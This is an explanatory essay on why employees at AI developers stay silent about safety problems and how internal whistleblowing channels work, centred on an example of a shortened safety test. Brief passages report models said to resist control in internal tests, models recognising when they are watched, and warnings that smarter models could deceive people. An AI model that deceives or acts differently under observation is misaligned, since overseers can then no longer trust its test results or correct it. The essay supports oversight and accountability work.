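Others described fear of the technology more directly. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he feared AI would kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. Roy Bahat, an investor, said that sober researchers inside the companies were "now sounding terrified".

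Fear of how others would react had discouraged people from speaking out. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, said that for a long time people had not spoken too publicly because they were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist". He has an interest in portraying people who stay silent as privately agreeing with him, but some staff messages support his account. One Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's comments, "It's what we've all been saying", and another said that he had taken "the group chat public".

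Employees who raise safety concerns risk looking alarmist as well as being fired. Even if a company promises not to retaliate, it can't guarantee that colleagues will take a warning seriously. Staff discussed their concerns in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some may have wanted to hide these conversations from their employers, though many people use encrypted chats for ordinary gossip.

If Anthropic staff had been saying the same things privately for some time, fear of the technology alone does not explain why several AI workers spoke publicly that week. The July break-in may have increased their fear, or Coxon's resignation may have made speaking feel less risky. Both happened within two months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

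Kirsch and Hubinger also took a different risk from the one our engineer faces. They spoke as current employees, but they warned about AI in general, and many top executives agree that the technology poses risks. An engineer who reports that a manager stopped a test is accusing someone who may decide their promotion. Even someone whose fear of AI led them to warn the public could stay silent about the test because they fear that manager.

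## Why people who see a problem stay silent

An engineer may say nothing about the shortened test because they fear their manager. Without that fear, they might still stay silent because they think nobody would finish the test even if they reported the problem, or because they don't want to get the tester at the next desk into trouble. Each of these reasons needs a different remedy.

### Fear, futility and reluctance to hurt a colleague

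| Reason for silence | What the engineer thinks | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | My manager will find out and block my promotion | An anonymous way to report, and protection from retaliation |
| Futility | They will release the model on Friday whatever I say | Evidence that earlier reports changed something |
| Reluctance to hurt a colleague | My friend will get the blame | A review that looks for the cause before it looks for a culprit |

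The invented numbers from the cost-benefit account show how a company can pick the wrong remedy. An engineer who expected the manager to ignore an internal report gave it a 0.05 chance of success and a 0.15 chance of retaliation, so it was worth −0.25 years' pay. If getting a friend into trouble would feel as bad as losing another 0.3 years' pay, the value falls to −0.55. Ruling out retaliation would raise it only to −0.1, and the engineer would still say nothing. If the company instead raised the chance of success to 0.3 and left the risk of retaliation unchanged, the value would be 0.45, and the engineer would report the problem.

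Protecting people who report would matter more if the numbers were different. But companies can easily overlook employees who think reporting won't change anything, because people who have given up cause no trouble. The Psychologist describes a 2012 study in which Miceli, Near and colleagues suggested that organisations often concentrate on protecting people after they report. They recommended also teaching staff what counts as enough evidence, discouraging colleagues from dismissing one another's concerns, and giving employees more reason to believe they can make a difference.

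### How silence spreads through an organisation

The management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that silence can be collective as well as individual. In their theory, it starts with managers who dislike bad news and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and rarely ask for criticism. Employees talk to each other and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. A new engineer can pick up that belief within a month without seeing anyone punished.

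That paper was purely theoretical, but in 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin followed it with *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, based on interviews with 40 employees. Of these, 85% recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. As reasons for staying silent, about a quarter mentioned futility, slightly fewer mentioned punishment, and a fifth mentioned worry about the effect on someone else. The most common reason, given by 30%, was fear of looking like a troublemaker or complainer. A promise not to dismiss anyone does little to ease that fear, because the fear is about what other people will think.

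Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked at the unspoken rules that people apply when they consider speaking to a superior. From interviews at a large company, they identified five common beliefs:

- The boss will take criticism of a project personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in public.
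- Speaking up damages your career.

In later surveys, people who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent, even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other features of the person and the workplace. People often bring these beliefs from earlier jobs, so a new manager who welcomes criticism may still not hear any.

The rule about solid data is especially bad for AI safety. Our engineer has a log file showing that 30 tasks did not run. The solid data would be the results of those tasks, and nobody will have them unless someone speaks up first.

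The best-known remedy for silence is psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can speak up without being punished or humiliated. Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company for *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and discuss their errors, and those that did tended to perform better. The study can't establish that psychological safety came before good performance, since a team that is doing well may also feel safer.

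In an earlier study by Edmondson of eight hospital units, those with better teamwork recorded more medication errors. She concluded that their staff were more willing to report mistakes, not that they made more of them. An AI developer that receives no internal reports about testing therefore has little reason to assume its testing is sound.

Psychological safety mostly addresses fear. An engineer on a team with high psychological safety could tell colleagues over lunch about a shortened test and hear that they are all worried too. But if the team thinks executives have already set the launch date, they may not raise the concern with anyone else.

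### What people say they would do and what they do

Most people think they would speak up. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) compared such predictions with actual behaviour among students at VU University in Amsterdam.

A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each of 149 students for the names of a few fellow students. He then described an experiment in Rome that had cut six people off from sight and sound. All six had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked him to stop, and he had refused because stopping would have spoiled his data. He said he wanted to repeat the experiment on students, and he asked each student to write an enthusiastic message persuading the people they had named to take part. The message had to use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and it could not mention the harmful effects.

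The experimenter left the participant alone for three minutes to think. He then led them to a second room and left them for another seven minutes with a computer, a mailbox and forms from the university's research committee, which was still deciding whether to approve the experiment. Anyone who thought the experiment was unethical could tick a box on a form and put it in the mailbox anonymously.

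A separate group of 138 students read a detailed description of all this and predicted what they and the average student at their university would do.

| | Write the message | Refuse | Report the experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions about themselves | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| Predictions about the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| What students did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

Only 14 students reported the experimenter, and nine of them had written the message first. So someone who goes along with a wrong may still report it. An engineer, for example, might sign off on a shortened test and write to the safety team the next day.

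Fear of retaliation probably doesn't explain most of the silence, because the form was anonymous and the experimenter had no power over anyone's career. Students who complied said things like "It was expected of me". Some may have assumed that the committee already reviewing the experiment would spot the problem without their help. The students who refused to write often seemed to do nothing further, and Bocchiaro and colleagues suggest that it may not have occurred to them that they could.

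The reporters did not differ measurably from the others on any of six personality traits, but a group of 14 is too small to rule out a difference. The students also had only minutes to decide, while an engineer has days, during which they could gain or lose the courage to report.

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, ran a similar experiment with 600 students in Palermo, but measured only whether they refused to write the message. Of the students who read a description of the experiment, 86% said they would refuse, but only 21% of those who faced the experimenter alone actually refused. When two actors posing as students sat in the room and objected, 76% refused. When the experimenter only mentioned that an earlier student had refused, 26% refused, which is too close to 21% to count as a difference.

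So one teammate who objects to the shortened test in a meeting may influence our engineer much more than a rumour that somebody objected last year. Some of the students who refused were following the actors more than their consciences. One student said they would have written the message if the two women had not opposed it.

The Palermo results also suggest caution about the size of the gap. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo point out that asking "What would you do?" may itself hint that something is wrong, and an engineer who sees a test end early gets no such hint.

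### What hypothetical studies can still tell us

People might overestimate their courage and still be right about what would influence them. If so, hypothetical cases would be a good way to learn why people report, even though they would poorly predict how many do. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) tested this in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, a meta-analysis that combined 193 correlations from earlier studies, covering 26 samples and 18,781 people. They compared the factors linked to saying one would report with those linked to having reported.

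Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly linked to the intention to report than to actual reporting. This may be because a hypothetical case gives participants only a few facts, so each fact has a large effect on their answer. In a real case, other circumstances can also affect an engineer's decision, such as a mortgage, a tired manager or a backlog of messages.

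Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran were surprised to find that people closer to the wrongdoer were more likely to say they would report. Waytz and colleagues later found the opposite when they asked people about reporting relatives and strangers, so the findings conflict even on whether people say they would spare someone close to them.

In *Intention without action* (2021), Oelrich objects that the meta-analysis mixed studies with different designs and lacked data on several factors. He surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia about hypothetical and real decisions about whether to report. The same factors mattered in both, but employees underestimated how strongly retaliation and their company's compliance measures, such as training, would affect a real decision.

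These findings are hard to reconcile. Oelrich found that retaliation had a larger effect on real decisions than on imagined ones, while the survey of American federal employees linked fear of reprisal only to imagined ones. The two studies asked different people about different kinds of wrongdoing, and both relied on what employees remembered or chose to admit.

Studies of hypothetical cases can suggest which factors to investigate, but they are a bad basis for forecasts. If 90% of the staff at an AI developer said in a survey that they would report a skipped safety test, the company would learn that its staff think reporting is right, but it could not assume that 90% would do it. It also could not correct the survey figure with the Amsterdam students' ratio of about seven predicted reports to one real one, because nothing suggests that the ratio is the same for engineers.

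### How a skipped check comes to seem normal

An engineer can also avoid deciding whether to speak up by concluding that there is nothing to report. Colleagues may encourage this by saying that the previous model passed the same tasks, that another team will catch any problem, or that a less careful rival will release its own model next week. Each of these reasons could be true, which makes them hard to dismiss. An engineer can ask whether anyone gave the reason before the test stopped or only afterwards.

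Such explanations may weaken a motive for reporting. *Examining Whistleblowing Intention* found that Pakistani telecoms employees who thought wrongdoing was serious were more willing to report it partly because they expected to regret staying silent. An engineer who has accepted that the missing tasks were unimportant expects no such regret. The study measured only intentions to report.

Repetition makes the excuses more convincing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book on the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. People working on the shuttle had seen damage to the seals in its rocket boosters on earlier flights. They came to treat the damage as acceptable because those flights had returned safely.

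AI researchers compared their work to Russian roulette in interviews with Gladstone AI, a company preparing a report for the US State Department. Gladstone's Edouard Harris summarises the attitude as "we pulled the trigger, and hey, we're fine, so let's pull the trigger again" (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*).

Three safe releases in a row are weak evidence that the tasks missing from the shortened tests don't matter, though they would feel like proof. Even if each shortened test carried a 10% chance of letting a harmful model through, the company would release three models in a row without harm 73% of the time (0.9³).

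Deadlines give product teams a reason to skip reviews. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Interviewees said that product teams often consulted them only after training a model and shortly before launching it, when any serious recommendation meant a delay. One former employee, whom the researchers call Sam, said that nobody was hostile to her suggestions and that "there was more just this pressure to get this thing out". Reviews went better when they started early, while the team could still change the design easily.

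The companies also measured growth and revenue much more readily than harm. An intern called James had to look for evidence that leaving a feature unrestricted would cost his company more money than restricting it. He never saw evidence that concrete, so the company counted the feature's success but not its possible harm. He also had three bosses in three months. When teams change that often, the person who promised to run the missing tasks next time may no longer be on the team by then.

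### When raising concerns is part of the job

Ali and colleagues found that raising concerns was personally risky even for many employees with "ethics" or "responsible AI" in their job descriptions. Their companies had published principles and hired people to apply them, but often gave those people no authority to delay a product. They had to persuade colleagues one at a time, and if they pushed too hard, they could lose the goodwill they depended on.

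Some interviewees adapted by softening what they said. A doctoral student called Kate, who had worked at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them make a better product instead. This approach is often sensible and may get more problems fixed than a formal complaint. But a danger that doesn't affect product quality is hard to raise this way.

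Others left, including Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He realised that if a problem surfaced near a launch, he would be the one who had to blow the whistle, and "there were really no protections in place for me". He resigned before any such problem arose, so he never had to choose between reporting and staying silent. When people like Dave leave, the company has fewer staff who would notice the next problem, and no record of a concern.

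Several interviewees thought that people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often also the most committed to the work, faced the greatest risk. They pointed to Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported. Managers could remain unaware of ethical problems. A director at a large company said he had never seen one near or after a launch and that such issues "rarely surface" because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

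Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or privacy, and four who took part refused to be recorded. The sample therefore probably leaves out the most frightened employees, along with contented ones who had no reason to reply. The interviews also cover ethics in general, such as bias in products, and the researchers do not name the companies. The interviews are good evidence of how a concern can fail without anyone forbidding employees to raise it, but not of how often that happens at the developers of the most powerful models.

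### What AI staff have told outsiders anonymously

Gladstone's report, published in March 2024, drew on conversations with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Perrigo describes several concerns staff had shared privately. One person said their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another thought theirs lacked adequate measures to contain a system as capable as a human, even though the company expected to build one soon. A person with direct knowledge of one company's practices believed it was gaming its safety tests.

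Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said many of these people worried that they would lose influence over later decisions if they went public. This motive differs from fear, a belief that speaking up is futile, or a wish to spare a colleague. Protection from dismissal would only partly address this worry, because a company can keep employees on the payroll but stop inviting them to meetings.

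The four companies did not immediately respond to Perrigo's request for comment. They would have struggled to rebut specific claims, since Gladstone did not say which company each one concerned. Harris described his team as a clearing house for researchers who already doubted that their companies were on a safe path, so we can't tell from the excerpts how many of their colleagues agreed. Gladstone also used the report to argue for government action, which gave it a reason to select the most worrying remarks. The report is now mainly useful as a record of what some staff would say privately in 2024.

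By November 2026, staff were telling the press about particular unreleased models. Mills's sources told her that these models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies. One researcher warned that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

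An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic might slow down even at its own expense. Anthropic also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In these replies, the companies accept much of the technical worry. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Mills's article contains no response from executives to the charge that they would put profits first.

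More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, and that many people are less likely than one or two to be motivated by a single grudge. But the article does not specify how many of them work at the companies, how senior they are, or how many saw the tests firsthand. Some may have been repeating the same colleague's account. Even if all of them were employees, they would be a small part of companies with thousands of staff. Other outlets soon repeated the story, making it more prominent but adding no independent evidence.

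Anonymity also protects people who would otherwise stay silent, so ignoring unnamed sources would mean ignoring many of the people with the most to lose. A reader can reasonably conclude that serious doubts exist inside both companies without assuming that most staff share them.

### Where staff disagree openly

Many AI employees do speak up. Examples in The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* include Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who warned publicly in September 2026 that models increasingly recognise when someone is watching them. This makes their behaviour in tests harder to trust. He spoke under his own name while OpenAI was still building such models, as Evan Hubinger did at Anthropic.

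Some executives have made similar arguments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Employees take less of a risk in saying that AI is moving too fast when their chief executive has already said so. The dismissals at OpenAI that October may still have made some staff more careful.

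Whether people stay silent therefore depends on the subject and who is listening. Mills's sources described lively debates inside their companies but would not let her print their names. An engineer might argue in a meeting that the company should stop training new models, then decide not to mention that a friend's test ended 30 tasks early.

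## Internal reporting channels and whether they work

If the engineer mentions the shortened test, it will probably be to someone inside the company. The engineer can talk to the manager informally, or use a formal channel if that conversation fails or feels too risky. A formal channel has rules for who receives a report, who investigates it, and what the person who made it is told afterward.

OpenAI has published the fullest set of such rules among the leading AI developers, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It released a three-page version after a public row over its exit agreements (OpenAI, 2024) and replaced it in January 2026 with a 13-page Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026). Suppose our engineer works under that policy.

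### Two routes for the same test

OpenAI separates "misconduct" from "AI safety concerns". Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, including intentionally violating OpenAI's rules on testing AI safely. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in its launch processes and failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

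The shortened test could be a safety concern, if the manager wrongly believed that another team had run the last 30 tasks, or misconduct, if managers knowingly broke a testing rule for the third time. An engineer with only a log file can't tell which it is, and OpenAI treats the two very differently.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No deadline |
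| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The Compliance team, with subject experts |
| What they ask | Did anyone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide, with enough information? |
| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances | A message when the review ends, with no deadline |
| Later contact | For some concerns, a possible check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing | None promised |

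OpenAI states that the safety review is not a formal investigation. Compliance may conclude that the matter is a business decision that the appropriate people have already made. This is reasonable, because a company could hardly release anything if one employee's disagreement could overturn a launch. But it means the review works best when executives didn't know about the missing tasks. If they knew and launched anyway, the review can end without anyone running those tasks.

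If our engineer reports a concern on Wednesday about a model that ships on Friday, the acknowledgement might not arrive until launch day, even on the faster route. OpenAI does not promise to hold a release while it looks into a concern.

### Anonymity in a small team

An engineer who is afraid of their manager can use OpenAI's Integrity Line, which takes spoken and written reports. Compliance staff can ask the engineer questions through the line without learning who they are, and OpenAI says it can't access the metadata that would identify them.

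The content of the report may still identify the engineer. If only eight people knew that the test stopped early, the manager can try to guess which of them reported it. Leaving out details makes guessing harder, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. A detail such as "the log shows 70 of 100 tasks" is precise enough to check, but it also narrows down who could have written the report.

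Engineers who give their names when reporting a concern depend on the company's discretion. OpenAI promises to share their identity only with people who need it. AIWI points out that only the policy's appendix for the European Union promises to get the person's consent before sharing it, so an engineer in Dublin has a firmer assurance than one in San Francisco.

Staff may also judge an internal reporting channel by how the company treats leaks. AIWI's collection of cases includes anonymous press disclosures from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and had used it to work out which employees could have leaked information to journalists. Leaking to the press is different from reporting internally, but an engineer who hears about this may wonder what else the company could search.

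### When the concern is about the people in charge

At the end of a misconduct investigation, the investigator talks to colleagues in departments such as human resources, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to settle the outcome. This should work if a single tester broke the rules, but is much less reassuring if the head of research set the launch date and told everyone to meet it, because the investigator's managers may answer to the same executives.

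Compliance can take safety concerns to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on risk), or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. But Compliance makes that choice, and AIWI found no direct route to the committee for an employee who disagrees with the result. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, want OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the advisory group. With that power, leadership could reject an engineer's concern even if the group agreed with it.

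OpenAI told the institute in a survey that staff can report to a board member or board committee. The institute awarded full marks for a route around senior executives. But the January policy does not list the board among the places where staff can take a concern, so an engineer who read only the policy would not know about this route.

In mid-2026, Meta was developing a procedure that would let employees report catastrophic AI risks anonymously. All reports would ultimately reach an internal governance team, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer. The Chief AI Officer would therefore be among those receiving a complaint that he or she had rushed a release.

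Company lawyers have a similar conflict of interest. AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that lawyers who receive a complaint must serve the company's interests, not the whistleblower's. Under OpenAI's 2024 policy, reports went through its legal team. The 2026 version gives Compliance the central role. AIWI considers this an improvement but still can't tell how independent Compliance is from the lawyers and executives.

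OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all told the Future of Life Institute that the staff who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without asking permission. If true, that would resolve much of this worry. But the companies were describing themselves, and none of the nine companies in the index earned points for having an outsider audit its reporting system.

### Hearing back

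If the review succeeds and somebody runs the missing tasks, but the engineer never hears about it, it will look to them as if the report was ignored. They may then decide that reporting is futile and keep quiet next time, even though the channel worked.

OpenAI commits to communicating outcomes "to the extent appropriate" and warns that some employees will remain dissatisfied. Confidentiality limits what a company can reveal about disciplining a manager, but it is a weaker excuse in a case like this one, because Compliance could tell the engineer, without exposing anybody, that the last 30 tasks had now run.

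An engineer who thinks the company's answer to a concern is wrong has few options inside the company. AIWI found no appeal process in OpenAI's policy. In the 2026 index, Google was the only company to earn any points for having an appeal process, with 5 out of 10.

### What the other developers have published

Anthropic followed OpenAI in December 2025 by publishing one of its reporting policies, which covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's commitments on managing dangerous capabilities. It has not published its broader internal policy on breaches of law, company policies and Anthropic's standards. The other developers in the index have published codes of conduct, short statements or nothing.

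The table shows the situation in mid-2026, based on the companies' documents and their answers to the institute's surveys. The last column is the institute's average score for the quality of each policy.

| Company | Public policy? | Who may report | What counts | Anonymous reports | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Staff, interns, contractors and others working for it | Misconduct, and any good-faith AI safety concern | Yes | 5.4 |
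| Anthropic | In part | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners, suppliers | Publicly, breaches of its scaling policy; more in the internal policy | Yes | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's code of conduct | Staff and the extended workforce | Concerns under Google's code | The institute credited no two-way system | 5.6 |
| Meta | No, only a summary in its code of conduct | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners, suppliers | Breaches of law or its AI framework, and other credible safety concerns | Planned for AI risks | 4.7 |
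| xAI | No | Employees | Publicly, imminent threats to public safety, reported to government | The institute credited no two-way system | 1.0 |

All five companies say they forbid retaliation. OpenAI also tells staff that they may go to a government authority without warning the company first, but outside the European Union its policy contains no similar promise about journalists.

Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but the institute could not find the policy. Alibaba's code of ethics directs employees to a compliance officer and bans retaliation. The institute found no published policy from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

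Anthropic's narrower public policy would affect where our engineer could report. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for staff: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the scaling policy. The engineer could use the anonymous channel only if Anthropic had promised the full test in that policy. Otherwise, the engineer would have to rely on the forum or the unpublished internal policy.

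The wording of a company's safety commitments therefore also affects what employees can report. Bullock and Arnold objected to tying legal protection to broken promises because companies would then promise less. A channel limited to broken promises has the same weakness, since an employee can't use it to report a company for breaking a promise it has withdrawn. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitments on pausing development in the latest version of its scaling policy.

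Anthropic told the institute that it also covers credible safety concerns that break no specific policy, which should close this gap, but outsiders can't check the wording. When the public policy first appeared, AIWI was also unsure how far it covered research partners and contractors, and what legal basis Anthropic had for treating internal reports as protected.

### Reading the scores

The Future of Life Institute scores 29 features of each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10, in five groups. It gives zero when it has no information, so a company can raise its score just by disclosing what it already does. In July 2025, the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.44, Google DeepMind 1.54, and ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems, 8.35. By the end of that year, Anthropic had reached 4.7 and Google DeepMind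 4.9 in the next edition. Some of that rise may be real improvement, but the scores don't separate it from better disclosure.

Some individual scores are also surprising. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy plainly offers it. It got full marks for acknowledging reports quickly and giving feedback on time, but its policy sets those deadlines only for reports of misconduct. Without the marks for those two items, OpenAI's score for investigations would fall from 5.6 to 1.6, which is closer to what our engineer could expect when reporting a safety concern.

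The clearest result is that no company scored above zero for tracking how well its channel performs, for example by measuring how many people use it, how long investigations take or how satisfied users are. According to the institute, Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual statistics on their channels, so companies can release such figures.

AIWI reviewed the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy with outside specialists and made 13 recommendations. It judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when AIWI's comments arrived, so the comments may have had little influence on the changes.

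### What staff think of the channels

Employees may not trust a reporting policy even if it is well written. The anonymous survey by AIWI and Coventry University is meant to find out whether they do, with questions on what stops people speaking up and which channels they would use. It was still open in June 2026. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results but not to rank the companies.

Every question in AIWI's survey is optional, and people need not name their employer, which should reassure frightened staff. To keep impostors out, AIWI relies on how it recruits people, looks for inconsistent answers, and asks trivial questions that only someone inside the industry could answer. These checks may work, but they can't make the sample representative. If many respondents leave out their employer, the results also won't show whether staff at one company trust their internal channel more than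 staff at another do.

The index includes a simple measure that companies could use themselves, which is whether 70% of staff agree, in at least one anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

Public cases offer some evidence. AIWI studied six named whistleblowers from AI and technology companies and found that all had tried internal channels first. Jack Poulson, for instance, spent about a month asking within Google for explanations about a censored search engine for China before he resigned. AIWI also collected 16 cases in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. It says that in each case the internal channel didn't exist for that concern, was inadequate, or was part of the problem.

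Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who worked on the Edward Snowden documents, reports a similar impression. Almost all the whistleblowers the journalist had dealt with had tried an official channel before going to the press or legislators.

We can't tell from either source how often internal channels fail. An engineer whose report got the missing tasks run has no reason to contact a journalist and will not appear in a list of public cases. AIWI also relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts. The cases are better evidence that people who go public usually raised their concerns with their employer first.

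### Why many reports can be a good sign

The best-known evidence on whether internal channels help comes from other industries. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed records from a firm that runs reporting systems for many American companies. Companies whose systems were used more tended to face fewer lawsuits and government fines afterwards, and to pay smaller amounts.

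A company that receives more reports may have fewer problems, because the number of reports depends on both how many problems there are and what share of them staff report. Suppose one company has 100 problems and its staff report 10% of them, while another has 50 problems and its staff report 60%. The second company receives 30 reports to the first's 10, but its management hasn't heard about only 20 problems, compared with 90 at the first. In Edmondson's hospital units, better teams recorded more errors, which fits the same pattern.

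Stubben and Welch could not control which companies had busy reporting channels, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that evidence shows good internal systems reduce misconduct, which is a stronger claim than their result supports.

It also applies only partly to AI developers. Lawsuits and fines measure legal trouble, and a developer that shortens a test without breaking the law may face neither, even if the model is dangerous.

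### Whether channels fix problems or contain them

Companies can make a good case for hearing concerns first. A research lead can have the last 30 tasks of a test run tonight, while a regulator might need days to learn what the test measures. Insiders also have the context to judge a concern. OpenAI argues that safety concerns are often best discussed in ordinary research and launch meetings because judging them takes a lot of background knowledge.

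Confidentiality also matters, because a public report on the shortened test could reveal what the model might help a criminal do. When OpenAI (2026) announced its policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It still forbids revealing trade secrets, partly for national security reasons, except in legally protected disclosures. An article in Transformer accepts that executives have reason to fear staff releasing secrets in the name of whistleblowing.

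Critics reply that the people accused of wrongdoing may control the inquiry, or employ those who do. They can point to Meta's planned route and to OpenAI's power to override its own advisory group. When someone reports internally, the company also learns before any outsider that they are unhappy and what evidence they have. The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, especially those that company lawyers run.

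AIWI supports this caution with research by Kohn and colleagues on retaliation cases brought under American federal law. In more than nine out of ten of these cases, the whistleblower had reported internally. That figure is weak evidence of how risky internal reporting is. If 95 of every 100 whistleblowers report internally, they could make up most retaliation cases even if reporting externally were more dangerous. To compare the risks, we would need to know how many people reported each way without suffering retaliation.

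Some companies seem to see scrutiny of their reporting channels as a threat. Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. Meta is enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, and the index's reviewers think this undermines its otherwise reasonable policy scores.

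Staff can also use a reporting channel to report colleagues who raise concerns. Under its policy, OpenAI asks staff to report unauthorised disclosures made to third parties, and the company accused the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 of mishandling sensitive information. Any company with secrets needs such a rule, but a safety researcher who works with outside evaluators may fear being reported by a colleague through the same channel.

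Much of this dispute depends on which problem the engineer has found. AIWI advises insiders to ask how likely senior management is to be unaware of the issue, and to get independent legal advice before escalating anything serious. If a tester lost track of the last 30 tasks, an internal report may be the quickest way to get them run. If executives read the log and approved the launch anyway, a review of whether the right people had enough information could find that they did.

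## When staff take a concern outside the company

If the engineer reports the shortened test internally, the company may answer that executives knew about the missing tasks and approved the launch anyway. The engineer can then accept the answer, resign, or take the concern to someone outside the company.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed similar choices in his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. He counted both complaints to a superior and public protest as voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives them more reason to speak up first. Managers may listen more carefully to someone who could leave but hasn't.

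Resignations can also reduce complaints inside a company, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave. If three safety researchers quietly quit over shortened tests, there might be no one left to object the next time the company shortens one.

Hirschman noticed that some people can't escape an organization's effects by leaving it. A parent who moves a child out of a bad public school still lives among people the school taught badly. An engineer who resigns over a dangerous model still lives in a world with that model in it. Hirschman thought people in this position had a reason to resign in protest and keep fighting from outside.

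### What moves a concern outward

In *Whistleblowing as a Protracted Process* (2019), Wim Vandekerckhove and Arron Phillips used records from a British advice line for whistleblowers to study reporting as a series of attempts. People typically raised a concern two or three times inside the organisation before taking it outside, if they ever did. They tended to choose a more independent recipient each time. An engineer at an AI company might try their manager first, then the safety team, then a board member, and finally a regulator.

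The most obvious reason for staff to take a concern outside the company is that nobody inside acted on it. Shane Jones, for example, raised his concerns about Microsoft's image generator internally before he went to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate. AIWI announced that all six named whistleblowers it studied had tried internal channels first, but the list in its *Case Studies* records an internal step for only four: Jones, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google, and Lukasz Krupski at Tesla. For Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and for the "Right to Warn" letter, it lists only regulators and the public.

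Staff who have a concern about leadership may also have nobody inside the company to appeal to. Gebru's manager had approved her research on AI risks before Google's executives blocked its publication, so appealing to her manager would not have helped.

Staff may also go outside the company because a concern is urgent, and an internal review with no deadline is little use if the model ships in a few days. A regulator may be just as slow, so staff may take an urgent concern to a journalist when they would not take a less urgent one.

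Strong evidence makes an outside report more credible, especially to someone who has never met the employee. In at least 90% of Beri and Baker's 30 cases, the whistleblower knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. With only a log file, our engineer would struggle to convince a reporter who has never seen a dangerous-capability test.

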